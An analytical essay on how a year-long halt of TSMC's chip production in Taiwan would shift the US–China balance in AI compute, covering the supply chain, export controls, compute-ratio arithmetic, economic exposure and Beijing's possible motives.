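# How losing TSMC's production would shift the US–China balance in AI

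## Background: what TSMC makes and what losing it would mean

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, or foundry. It makes chips solely to other companies' designs, and its customers include Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Most of its factories, called fabs, are in Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

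AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. American AI companies depend on TSMC for almost all of theirs. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best of these chips out of China, and China has been building up a weaker supply of its own. A halt in production at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would therefore affect the two countries differently. Whether it would narrow the gap between American and Chinese AI depends a good deal on which production steps stopped and for how long.

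### How an AI chip comes about

Nvidia's data-centre chips are a convenient example. The company launched its Blackwell generation in 2024 and an upgrade, Blackwell Ultra, in 2025. It expected to start shipping the next generation, Rubin, between about August 2026 and January 2027. Nvidia's February 2026 annual report names the main companies that help build its products, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) traces the whole of the same supply chain.

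| Step | Who does it for a Blackwell chip | Home country of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States (Micron) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron | Taiwan |

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, and produces a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. Nvidia owns no fabs, so it hands these files to TSMC.

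Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report on the industry, describes the production cycle. The fab lays a thin film on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive resist and projects a circuit pattern onto the resist with a lithography machine. Etching strips away the film that the resist no longer protects. Ion implantation then forms the transistors by driving atoms of other elements into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Layers of copper wiring go on top. Semiconductor production can take more than a thousand steps, and some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures that Marciniak cites.

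Each generation of this technology is called a process node and has a name such as 7nm or 3nm, with smaller numbers meaning denser transistors. TSMC makes Blackwell on a node called N4, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*, a quarterly tracker. Each wafer carries many copies of the processor, called dies. Some dies don't work, so the fab tests them all before cutting up the wafer. The share that works is called the yield, and a low yield makes each working die more expensive.

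TSMC is a bottleneck for the rest of the industry, but it also depends on a few foreign suppliers. Its leading nodes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Much of the other equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms also supply a large share of the wafers and photoresist.

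AI processors need fast access to data, which they get from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip, and perhaps the tightest constraint on output in late 2025. Memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them with the processor dies into a single chip, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), has also been scarce since AI demand surged in 2023. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its monthly capacity target for CoWoS to 125,000 wafers, compared with 165,000 for its 3nm node. Losing Taiwan would halt both die production and packaging there, and a rival foundry that could make the dies would still have to find someone to package them.

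Server assembly is easier to move. The big contract manufacturers are Taiwanese but do much of their work outside Taiwan. *Taiwan at the Core* describes AI server lines shifting from the US–Mexico border region to Texas.

The cost of AI chips understates their importance, because they make up a modest part of spending on AI data centres, which are useless without them. Epoch AI estimates that producing chips for the four designers it covers cost about $53 billion in 2025, including dies, packaging, memory and surrounding parts. The market research firm TrendForce's growth figures in *Taiwan at the Core* suggest that the nine largest cloud companies had capital spending of roughly $460 billion that year, though not all of it went on AI.

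### TSMC's share

TSMC is usually said to make "more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips". Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) and DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) both use this figure. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) points out that the US Commerce Department reported that share in April 2024, and only for the most advanced logic chips, meaning processors, not memory. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* makes a slightly different claim, that about 90% of the advanced logic chips AI requires physically come from Taiwan. These figures are all given without the node at which "most advanced" begins, and the number has hardly changed in years, so it looks more like a rule of thumb than a fresh measurement.

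Recent figures for TSMC's share of wider markets are lower. Counterpoint Research puts its share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, with Samsung at 6% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 5%. TrendForce put TSMC's share at a record 72.5% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). IDC uses a broader market definition that includes companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips, and Zeng expects TSMC to have 44% of that market in 2026.

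Estimates of advanced capacity also depend on which companies and nodes they count. TrendForce's forecast for the last quarter of 2025, in *Taiwan at the Core*, gave TSMC 69% of advanced capacity, Samsung 21% and Intel 10%. But it compared only those three companies and counted everything from 16nm down, including nodes well behind those used for leading AI chips. A projection for 2029 by Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute gives TSMC 85% of world capacity at 4 to 6nm, 69% at 3nm and 53% at 2nm, assuming every company builds what it has announced.

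TSMC's hold thus looks weakest at the newest node. Intel and Samsung both brought 2nm-class products to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but those products were a PC processor and a phone chip. The old figure holds up rather well for AI chips. Huawei, the one large designer with a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and TSMC made almost all the rest.

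### Why China is in a different position

Huawei has a separate supply chain because of American export controls. Early controls targeted particular Chinese companies and some chipmaking equipment. In August 2022 Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, and from October 2022 the rules covered advanced AI chips broadly. Washington extended them to more Nvidia models a year later, and in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. It later allowed some sales. Nvidia reports about $60 million of H20 sales under licences received in August 2025. It also received a licence in February 2026 to sell small amounts of the more powerful H200, but had earned no revenue from it by the time of its annual report. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese customers from buying. Nvidia describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing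 market.

Besides finished chips, the United States and several allies restrict exports of HBM and of logic dies, which are what a foundry sells, so a Chinese company cannot have TSMC make a leading AI processor from its design as Nvidia does. They also restrict chipmaking machines. SMIC has no EUV lithography and must use DUV, which has a longer wavelength. The finest patterns therefore need repeated exposures, which raises costs and lowers yield. China's legal supply of new AI chips already comes largely from outside TSMC because of these controls, although smugglers still bring in Nvidia chips that TSMC made.

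### What counts as losing TSMC

A blockade of Taiwan could stop production without damaging a single fab. Marciniak stresses how many things a fab needs at once, including qualified machines, spare parts, service engineers, chemicals and energy. One missing input can halt output. Finished chips could not leave the island either. Klingler-Vidra expects even days or weeks without production to affect supplies and prices worldwide. But once traffic resumed, the same people could restart the same machines, so the loss would last roughly as long as the blockade plus the time needed to restart.

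Physical destruction would take far longer to undo. Missiles, sabotage or a severe earthquake could wreck the cleanrooms and the machines in them, and the replacements would have to come from the same handful of equipment makers. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly recommended threatening to destroy TSMC's plants to deter an invasion, and Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later took up the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States could instead disable the fabs without force, by forbidding its companies to supply or service them.

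That reply is about capture, in which China takes the fabs more or less whole. Capture could move capacity from one side to the other, whereas a blockade or a bombing would remove it. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the new owners could not maintain the equipment, let alone keep pace with competitors. This is persuasive about the long run, but it doesn't settle what China might produce with the parts already in store. The article does not estimate how long the lines could keep running on them.

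If TSMC lost its fabs in Taiwan, it would still have its plants in Arizona and Japan and the one it is building in Germany with European partners, but these would be badly weakened. The plants abroad rely on Taiwan for experienced engineers and for some later production steps. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, notes that leading-edge research, pilot runs and the know-how for nodes below 7nm remain on the island. The suppliers are also mostly in Taiwan. *Taiwan at the Core* describes most of the Taiwanese chemical and materials investments in the United States as partial relocations. The overseas plants could probably keep running their existing processes for some time, but it is much less clear where their next node would come from.

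Here, "loss of TSMC" means that its chip production in Taiwan stops for at least a year, whatever the cause. Its plants abroad are counted separately. The definition excludes a capture that leaves the fabs working for China. A stop of a few weeks would delay deliveries and raise prices, while a stop of a year or more, which is the main case, would remove a large part of the computing power that American companies expect to add.

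### Counting computing power

Comparing countries takes a common unit, because a million chips of one model can do several times the work of a million of another. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, by the figures of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines the unit this way:

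H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

The operations are "dense", meaning that the count excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of them as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

This measure records a chip's peak computing power but leaves out how fast memory feeds the processor and how well thousands of chips work together. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that adds memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the newest chips go mostly to American buyers, H100e figures probably understate the American lead in running AI agents.

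The counts are also estimates, and most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two. The database covers five large designers, including Huawei, and leaves out smaller ones. It includes chips that have been delivered but may not yet be running, and it doesn't subtract chips no longer in use.

The same unit measures both a country's installed stock, which is all the AI computing power it already has, and its yearly supply, which is what it adds in a year. Losing TSMC would cut the yearly supply but leave the installed stock in place, apart from wear. A separate measure, the capability lag, compares the quality of the two countries' AI models. It is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and it does not necessarily rise or fall with computing power.

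## The argument that China would gain from the loss

Losing TSMC would hurt both countries. Several American writers nevertheless expect it to help China in AI, because the United States has more to lose. They rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but it comes down to five premises:

1. The US supply of new AI chips depends on Taiwan.
2. China's supply depends on Taiwan much less.
3. China's own output of AI chips is large enough to matter.
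4. The United States could not rebuild its supply before China caught up.
5. Computing power largely decides how capable a country's AI is.

If all five hold, then after the loss of TSMC the gap between American and Chinese AI would narrow or even reverse.

American dependence on Taiwan, which gets most of the attention, and China's relative independence show only that the United States would be hurt more. How the gap changed afterwards would depend on China's own output. If Chinese fabs made very few AI chips, American companies could go years without new ones and keep most of their lead. China would have until the United States rebuilt its supply to catch up, and the link between computing power and capability would determine whether any of this affected the quality of the models.

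### Who makes the argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest case that China would gain. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the world's reliance on Taiwan for high-end AI chips a strategic vulnerability, and says many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years at 10% or more. It argues that the West has a decisive advantage in AI chips but that an invasion could reverse it, and that China could then gain "a decisive advantage in AI capabilities and potentially become a unipolar force", the world's single dominant power.

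A few lines later they make a milder claim, that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. They expect China to weather the shock because it invests heavily in domestic chipmaking. Each year it spends about as much as the United States committed in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidising American fabs. Spending on that scale makes the milder claim plausible, but it is weak evidence for a reversal because it doesn't show how many AI chips the money buys.

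Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI agents to do much of the work in future economies, so a nation's power would depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. On that view, a chip shortage could cause the United States to lose ground even if its models stayed the best in the world.

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains American strength in AI by arguing that "in the end, it all comes down to compute." TSMC relies on equipment from the United States and its allies, so the group places the company within the American sphere of influence. But if computing power decides the race, the same reasoning implies that losing TSMC's production would weaken the American position.

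Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, is more cautious. He wrote *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* (Ng, 2025) in response to news that China had barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. Ng took the ban as a sign that Beijing trusts its own chip industry, and pointed to DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model trained on 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Huawei also links 384 of these chips, which are weaker than Nvidia's, into one system, CloudMatrix 384, to compete with a 72-chip Nvidia system.

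Ng concludes from this that if China became independent of Taiwanese manufacturing much faster than the United States, the United States would be far more vulnerable to an earthquake or a war in Taiwan. If Chinese companies then ended up making a large fraction of the world's chips, China would, in Ng's view, gain "tremendous geopolitical influence".

The ban is ambiguous evidence that those conditions hold. A government can shut out a foreign supplier because domestic chips are good enough, or because they aren't yet and it wants to guarantee them customers. A training run on 1,000 chips is also small compared with those for leading models, which Hendrycks and colleagues say take tens of thousands.

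When the first Trump administration barred Huawei from TSMC in 2020, Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, warned that cutting China off would give it less reason to leave Taiwan's fabs alone. By February 2025, Thompson thought this had happened. *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* described China as "less dependent on Taiwan, even while we are more dependent on the island". Chinese companies were learning to manage with SMIC's 7nm chips. They could partly compensate for the weaker chips with better memory and with more data centres and power plants, which China builds faster than the United States does. American companies, meanwhile, were relying on TSMC to make their in-house chips as well as Nvidia's.

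Thompson expects rebuilding to be slow. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026) quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, telling investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build. Moving a chip to another company's process also takes years. But Thompson doesn't predict that China would overtake the United States. He estimates that Intel is only a few years behind TSMC at the leading edge, and the older, simpler chips used in cars and appliances might be harder for the United States to replace.

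### Losing less, narrowing the ratio and overtaking

That China would lose less, that the compute ratio would narrow, and that China would overtake the US are separate conclusions, though they are easy to confuse. A small example with invented numbers shows how much they can differ.

Suppose the United States has an installed stock of 800 units of computing power and China has 100. The United States normally adds 400 units a year and China adds 50. Losing TSMC cuts the American yearly supply by 90% and the Chinese supply by 20%, to 40 units each. For simplicity, yearly supply doesn't grow and old chips don't wear out.

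| | Today | In five years, with TSMC | In five years, without TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US installed stock | 800 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| Chinese installed stock | 100 | 350 | 300 |
| Compute ratio | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| US lead, in units | 700 | 2,450 | 700 |

China loses less than the United States. After five years it has 50 fewer units of compute than it would have had with TSMC running, while the United States has 1,800 fewer. The ratio of American to Chinese compute also falls by more than half. But both countries add 40 units a year during the disruption, so the American lead stays at 700 units. To catch up within five years, China would have to add 180 units a year, four and a half times its supply in the example.

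Let U and C be the American and Chinese installed stocks, and u and c the two countries' yearly supplies after the loss.

- The compute ratio falls if u/U < c/C, that is, if the Chinese stock grows by a larger percentage than the American one.
- China draws level after (U − C)/(c − u) years, and only if c is larger than u.

China starts with a much smaller stock of AI computing power than the United States, so even a modest supply makes that stock grow quickly in percentage terms. Once American supply had collapsed, China could narrow the ratio between the two stocks fairly easily. To overtake the United States, China would have to produce more AI computing power than the United States could still get from its remaining sources, and keep doing so for years.

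China could even lose fewer units than the United States and still fall further behind. If a milder disruption removed 40 of the United States' 400 units a year and 10 of China's 50, the United States would lose 10% of its supply and China 20%. After five years, the ratio would have risen from 8 to about 8.7.

Whether China gains also depends on what would have happened without the disruption. The table's baseline is a constant ratio of 8. If the American lead would otherwise have grown, losing TSMC might be a relative gain for China even if the ratio stayed where it is today.

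Hendrycks and colleagues move from unequal damage to a decisive Chinese advantage without a calculation connecting the two. Their conclusion is also about AI capabilities, so even a Chinese lead in chips would support it only if computing power largely determines how good the models are. Thompson and Ng mostly argue that China would be less vulnerable, which is much easier to defend.

### Why China's economy can be more exposed than its AI

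In an October 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Carey traces chips through input-output tables to model the effects of a shock to Taiwan and of economic decoupling. At first, the estimate makes even the claim that China would lose less than the United States look doubtful.

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. Economists use it to find dependence that ordinary trade figures miss. Suppose a dollar's worth of cars takes 2 cents of chips directly, plus 10 cents of circuit boards, and chips make up 30% of a circuit board's value. The boards contain another 3 cents of chips, so the car industry depends on 5 cents of chips for every dollar of cars, more than twice what it buys directly.

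With hundreds of industries in dozens of countries, the same calculation needs a matrix. If A holds the direct purchases per dollar of output, then A² gives the inputs that arrive through one intermediate supplier, A³ those that arrive through two, and so on. The total is:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Looking through the supply chain in this way can change the results considerably. Brookings' *Hidden Exposure* applied the method to American manufacturing and found that, by 2018, more than nine in ten sectors relied on China more than on any other foreign country. Chips are harder to analyze because the tables have usually grouped them with the rest of the electronics industry. Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, writing for the OECD, used newer data in which semiconductors are a separate industry.

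Economists then use this dependence to estimate how much output would be lost without some of the chips. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024) started with the industries that use chips directly, such as computers, machinery and motor vehicles, then added the spillovers to other industries. For instance, if car plants slow down, they buy less metal.

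China does badly on this kind of measure largely because it assembles so much of the world's electronics. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that trade data count the phones and computers China exports but not the chips inside them. Most of the chips that reach the United States arrive inside imported devices. If the chips ran out, Chinese assembly lines would stop, even where the final buyer was American. An older estimate also shows China losing more than the United States, though the difference is smaller. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, commissioned a confidential report in 2022 on a cut-off of Taiwan's chips. According to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*, it projected that output would fall by 11% in the United States and 16% in China.

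None of this contradicts the premise that China's AI chip supply depends less on Taiwan, because the two comparisons count different things. Economic exposure covers every industry that uses chips, in proportion to its size, and chips for AI are a small part of that. Take two invented countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total output that depends on Taiwanese chips | 3% | 8% |
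| Share of new AI computing power that depends on Taiwanese chips | 90% | 20% |

Country B's economy is about 2.7 times as exposed as Country A's, while Country A's AI supply is 4.5 times as exposed as Country B's. Export controls push China towards Country B's position. The controls have forced Chinese AI companies to look for processors made outside TSMC, but Chinese factories still buy foreign chips in bulk for phones, computers and cars.

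A slump would still affect AI indirectly. Chinese technology companies would have less money for data centres, and so would American ones after a stock market crash. Beijing could protect AI by giving it some of the SMIC wafers now used for phones, but only as far as SMIC's equipment allows. The figure of 2.7 doesn't measure any of these effects, so it can't be used to correct a forecast of the compute ratio.

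### Whether a relative gain would give Beijing a motive

The "silicon shield" is the idea that China would hesitate to attack an island whose chips the world needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that export controls may be turning this protection into a danger. China would lose less from a halt in the production of chips it can't buy, while the United States would still lose a great deal. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, an attack might help them both take Taiwan and level the AI race.

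Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also see a shrinking window for China to attack. They think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. As TSMC's plants abroad grow, an attack would do less damage to American AI, which gives Beijing a reason to act early if it is going to act at all. This complicates the case made by Hendrycks and colleagues for removing the vulnerability by building fabs in the United States. New fabs would make an attack less rewarding in the long run, but they could raise the risk of one in the years before they open.

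Thompson reaches a similar conclusion by considering what China would lose by waiting. In Thompson's view, waiting has favored Beijing until now, because its military and industrial strength has grown every year relative to its rivals. The prospect of militarily decisive American AI, with China cut off from the same chips, would make it prudent for Beijing to move sooner. In 2026, Thompson added that missiles could destroy the fabs without an invasion.

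Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan again. The United States would let Huawei manufacture at TSMC and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, while tightening the ban on chipmaking equipment so that SMIC fell behind. Thompson concedes that this would unleash Chinese AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes chip sales to China for that reason and has compared selling Nvidia's H200 there to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson would accept a fairly certain boost to Chinese AI in return for a lower risk of war. This makes sense only if access to chips strongly influences Beijing's decision about whether to go to war.

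The same facts have led to the opposite prediction about timing. Doomberg (2026), in *Flipping the Script*, expects Beijing to wait until Chinese AI has caught up, and then to use TSMC's plants as leverage over Washington. The newsletter was responding to Eyck Freymann's scenario in *Foreign Affairs*, in which China slowly squeezes Taiwan and the fabs keep running under Beijing's control. That scenario concerns control of TSMC, not its loss. Still, a set of incentives that can explain both an early attack and a late one is not much use for predicting either.

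Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) doubts that chips drive Beijing's Taiwan policy at all. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), Hsiao argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party wanted unification long before large language models existed, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, has tied his legacy to it. Hsiao also reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. A government that wanted to seize Taiwan's chipmaking capacity would be unlikely to impose such a rule.

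Hsiao's evidence from the proposed rule is strong against the idea that China wants to capture the fabs, but much weaker against the concern of Thompson, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick that China might want to deny them to the United States. Weaning Chinese companies off TSMC would be a sensible preparation for denial, because China would then lose less by shutting TSMC down. Beijing may also have other reasons for the rule, such as fear of further American controls.

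A better argument is that Beijing has long wanted unification, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick largely accept it. They call Taiwan's status a fundamentally political issue for China and expect politics to remain the most important consideration. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about the Chinese military's readiness. Chinese leaders may not believe that decisive AI is close. But a long-standing desire for unification doesn't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether AI could lead Beijing to act sooner than it otherwise would.

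An earlier article, CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War*, argues that Taiwan's chips raise the cost to China of using force without reducing its desire for unification. That cost is probably falling for AI chips, but it is still very high for the economy as a whole. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output. Earlier Bloomberg estimates, reported in Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026), show China's economy shrinking by 8.9% to 16.7%, depending on the scenario, and the American economy by 3.3% to 6.7%. These earlier estimates include the effects of sanctions and lost trade as well as missing chips. If Beijing attacked to slow American AI, it would be accepting a much deeper slump than the United States would suffer, in return for narrowing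 the American lead in compute with no assurance of overtaking it.

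## The size of the US lead in AI compute

China would start far behind the United States. According to a database that Epoch AI launched in October 2026, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. That puts the compute ratio, the US installed stock divided by China's, at about 7. Other estimates range from 5 to 14, mainly because they differ on which chips to count as China's.

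### What a halt in supply does to a lead

Let U and C again be the two installed stocks. The United States adds u₁ in the first year, u₂ in the second and so on, and China adds c₁, c₂ and so on. After t years:

compute ratio = (U + u₁ + … + uₜ − r) ÷ (C + c₁ + … + cₜ − s)

Here r and s are the American and Chinese chips that have failed or gone out of use by then.

If chip supply halted, the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute would stay the same unless China added more. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10. If neither country could get new chips and each lost a fifth of its old ones, they would have 56 and 8 units, and the ratio would still be 7. If only the American supply stopped, nothing wore out and China added 2 units a year, the ratio would fall to 5 after two years, but China would need 30 years to catch up.

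AI chips also wear out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their typical life at three to six years. Because the stock grew 2.6-fold last year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. If the supply of new chips stopped completely and every chip failed after exactly three years, the United States would lose about 15% of its stock in the first year, a total of nearly 40% by the end of the second, and the rest in the third. If chips lasted six years, it would lose only about 6% over the first three years. Six years is probably the better guide, because companies often retire chips when better ones arrive, and in a shortage they would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

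Installed compute would keep growing for a time after the fabs stopped. Chips take weeks or months to install after delivery, and Nvidia and other sellers hold unsold inventory that Epoch AI leaves out of its counts.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The 72% comes largely from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI could track them from there to the countries that import them. It then added an estimate of the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so the lead was still growing. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

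China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70%, about 14 times as much, and including smaller American owners would raise the ratio further.

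Epoch AI produced the ownership figures by estimating how many chips each designer had sold, then using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates to divide them among buyers. It estimated Nvidia's unit sales by dividing revenue by price, which gives about 2.5 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, some 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. For Huawei, it relied on outside analysts' estimates of volume, so the evidence for the Chinese side of the ratio is weaker.

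Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between 5% and 10%. The ownership data exclude smuggled chips, but some of them can appear in customs records. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

A rough sum supports this explanation. Chinese companies' share of the world's roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 was a little over 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute adds 660,000. The ownership data also omit smaller Chinese chip designers such as Alibaba and Cambricon, whose chips add about 200,000 according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the newsletter *ChinaTalk*. The total is about 1.9 million, or between 9% and 10% of the world's compute.

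ChinaTalk's own estimate is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, because it covers all the chips Chinese companies can use, including those they rent abroad. Its 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second author at the newsletter independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from the computing power that China's models need.

| What the estimate counts | US share | Chinese share | Compute ratio |
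|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by location (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |
| Chips by owner (Epoch AI, April 2026) | over 70% | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use (ChinaTalk; US share from Epoch AI) | 72% | 14% | about 5 |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. Location is still probably the best single guide to who could use a machine if TSMC's production were lost. In a war over Taiwan, the US government could quickly order American companies to stop renting chips to Chinese customers, but it couldn't switch off the chips inside China. After an earthquake, the rentals might well continue, and the ratio of 5 would be more accurate.

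### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI counted over 15 million H100e of AI compute worldwide when it released its sales database in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By April, its count had reached the 20 million used above.

The total has grown a great deal since then, but exactly how much is unclear. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so very large data centres on Epoch AI's list in July totalled about 12 million H100e, roughly 27% of all deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of 44 million. If the earlier total of 20 million grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach only about 32 million by the middle of 2026. The list includes sites under construction, which may account for some of the difference. Applying the location shares above to a total of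 32 to 44 million gives the United States roughly 23 to 32 million H100e and China 3 to 4.5 million.

The supply of new AI computing power is growing almost as fast as the total stock. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after rising about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further this year, but Epoch AI considers the evidence statistically weak. It notes that any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

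If installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the next twelve months of supply would be about one and a half times everything installed so far. Most of what the United States would lose with TSMC would therefore be chips that it didn't have yet. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, the in-house processors it supplies to Google, in a single quarter of 2026. That is slightly more than all the compute that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

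### The largest sites

Satellite images of individual data centres offer a check on these totals. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could handle, since chips turn the power they draw into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, about 286 megawatts in all, and three appeared to be running.

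The estimate of which chips were inside is based on what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. It comes to about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. On paper, a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100. The running part of the site therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

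The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger is now about as big as the Google site that was the world's largest in Epoch AI's data in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e.

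DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a bigger site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Even if each chip matched an H100, 160,000 of them would provide only about a seventh of Colossus 2's current compute.

The gap between the two countries' largest data centres is about twice as wide as the gap between their total stocks of compute. According to Liang, only three of the 60 largest data centres are in China, so more of its compute must be in smaller ones. This makes training very large models harder, because that is easier with many chips in one place. It matters less for running finished models, since a company can spread its users over many sites.

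### Where the ratio is heading with TSMC running

The ratio would change over the next few years even if nothing happened to Taiwan. In December 2026, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, published two scenarios in *Recursive Self-Denial*. The paper divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, so its ratios are most comparable to the ChinaTalk figure of 5.

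In the first scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, it cracks down on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China.

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 (the peak) | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

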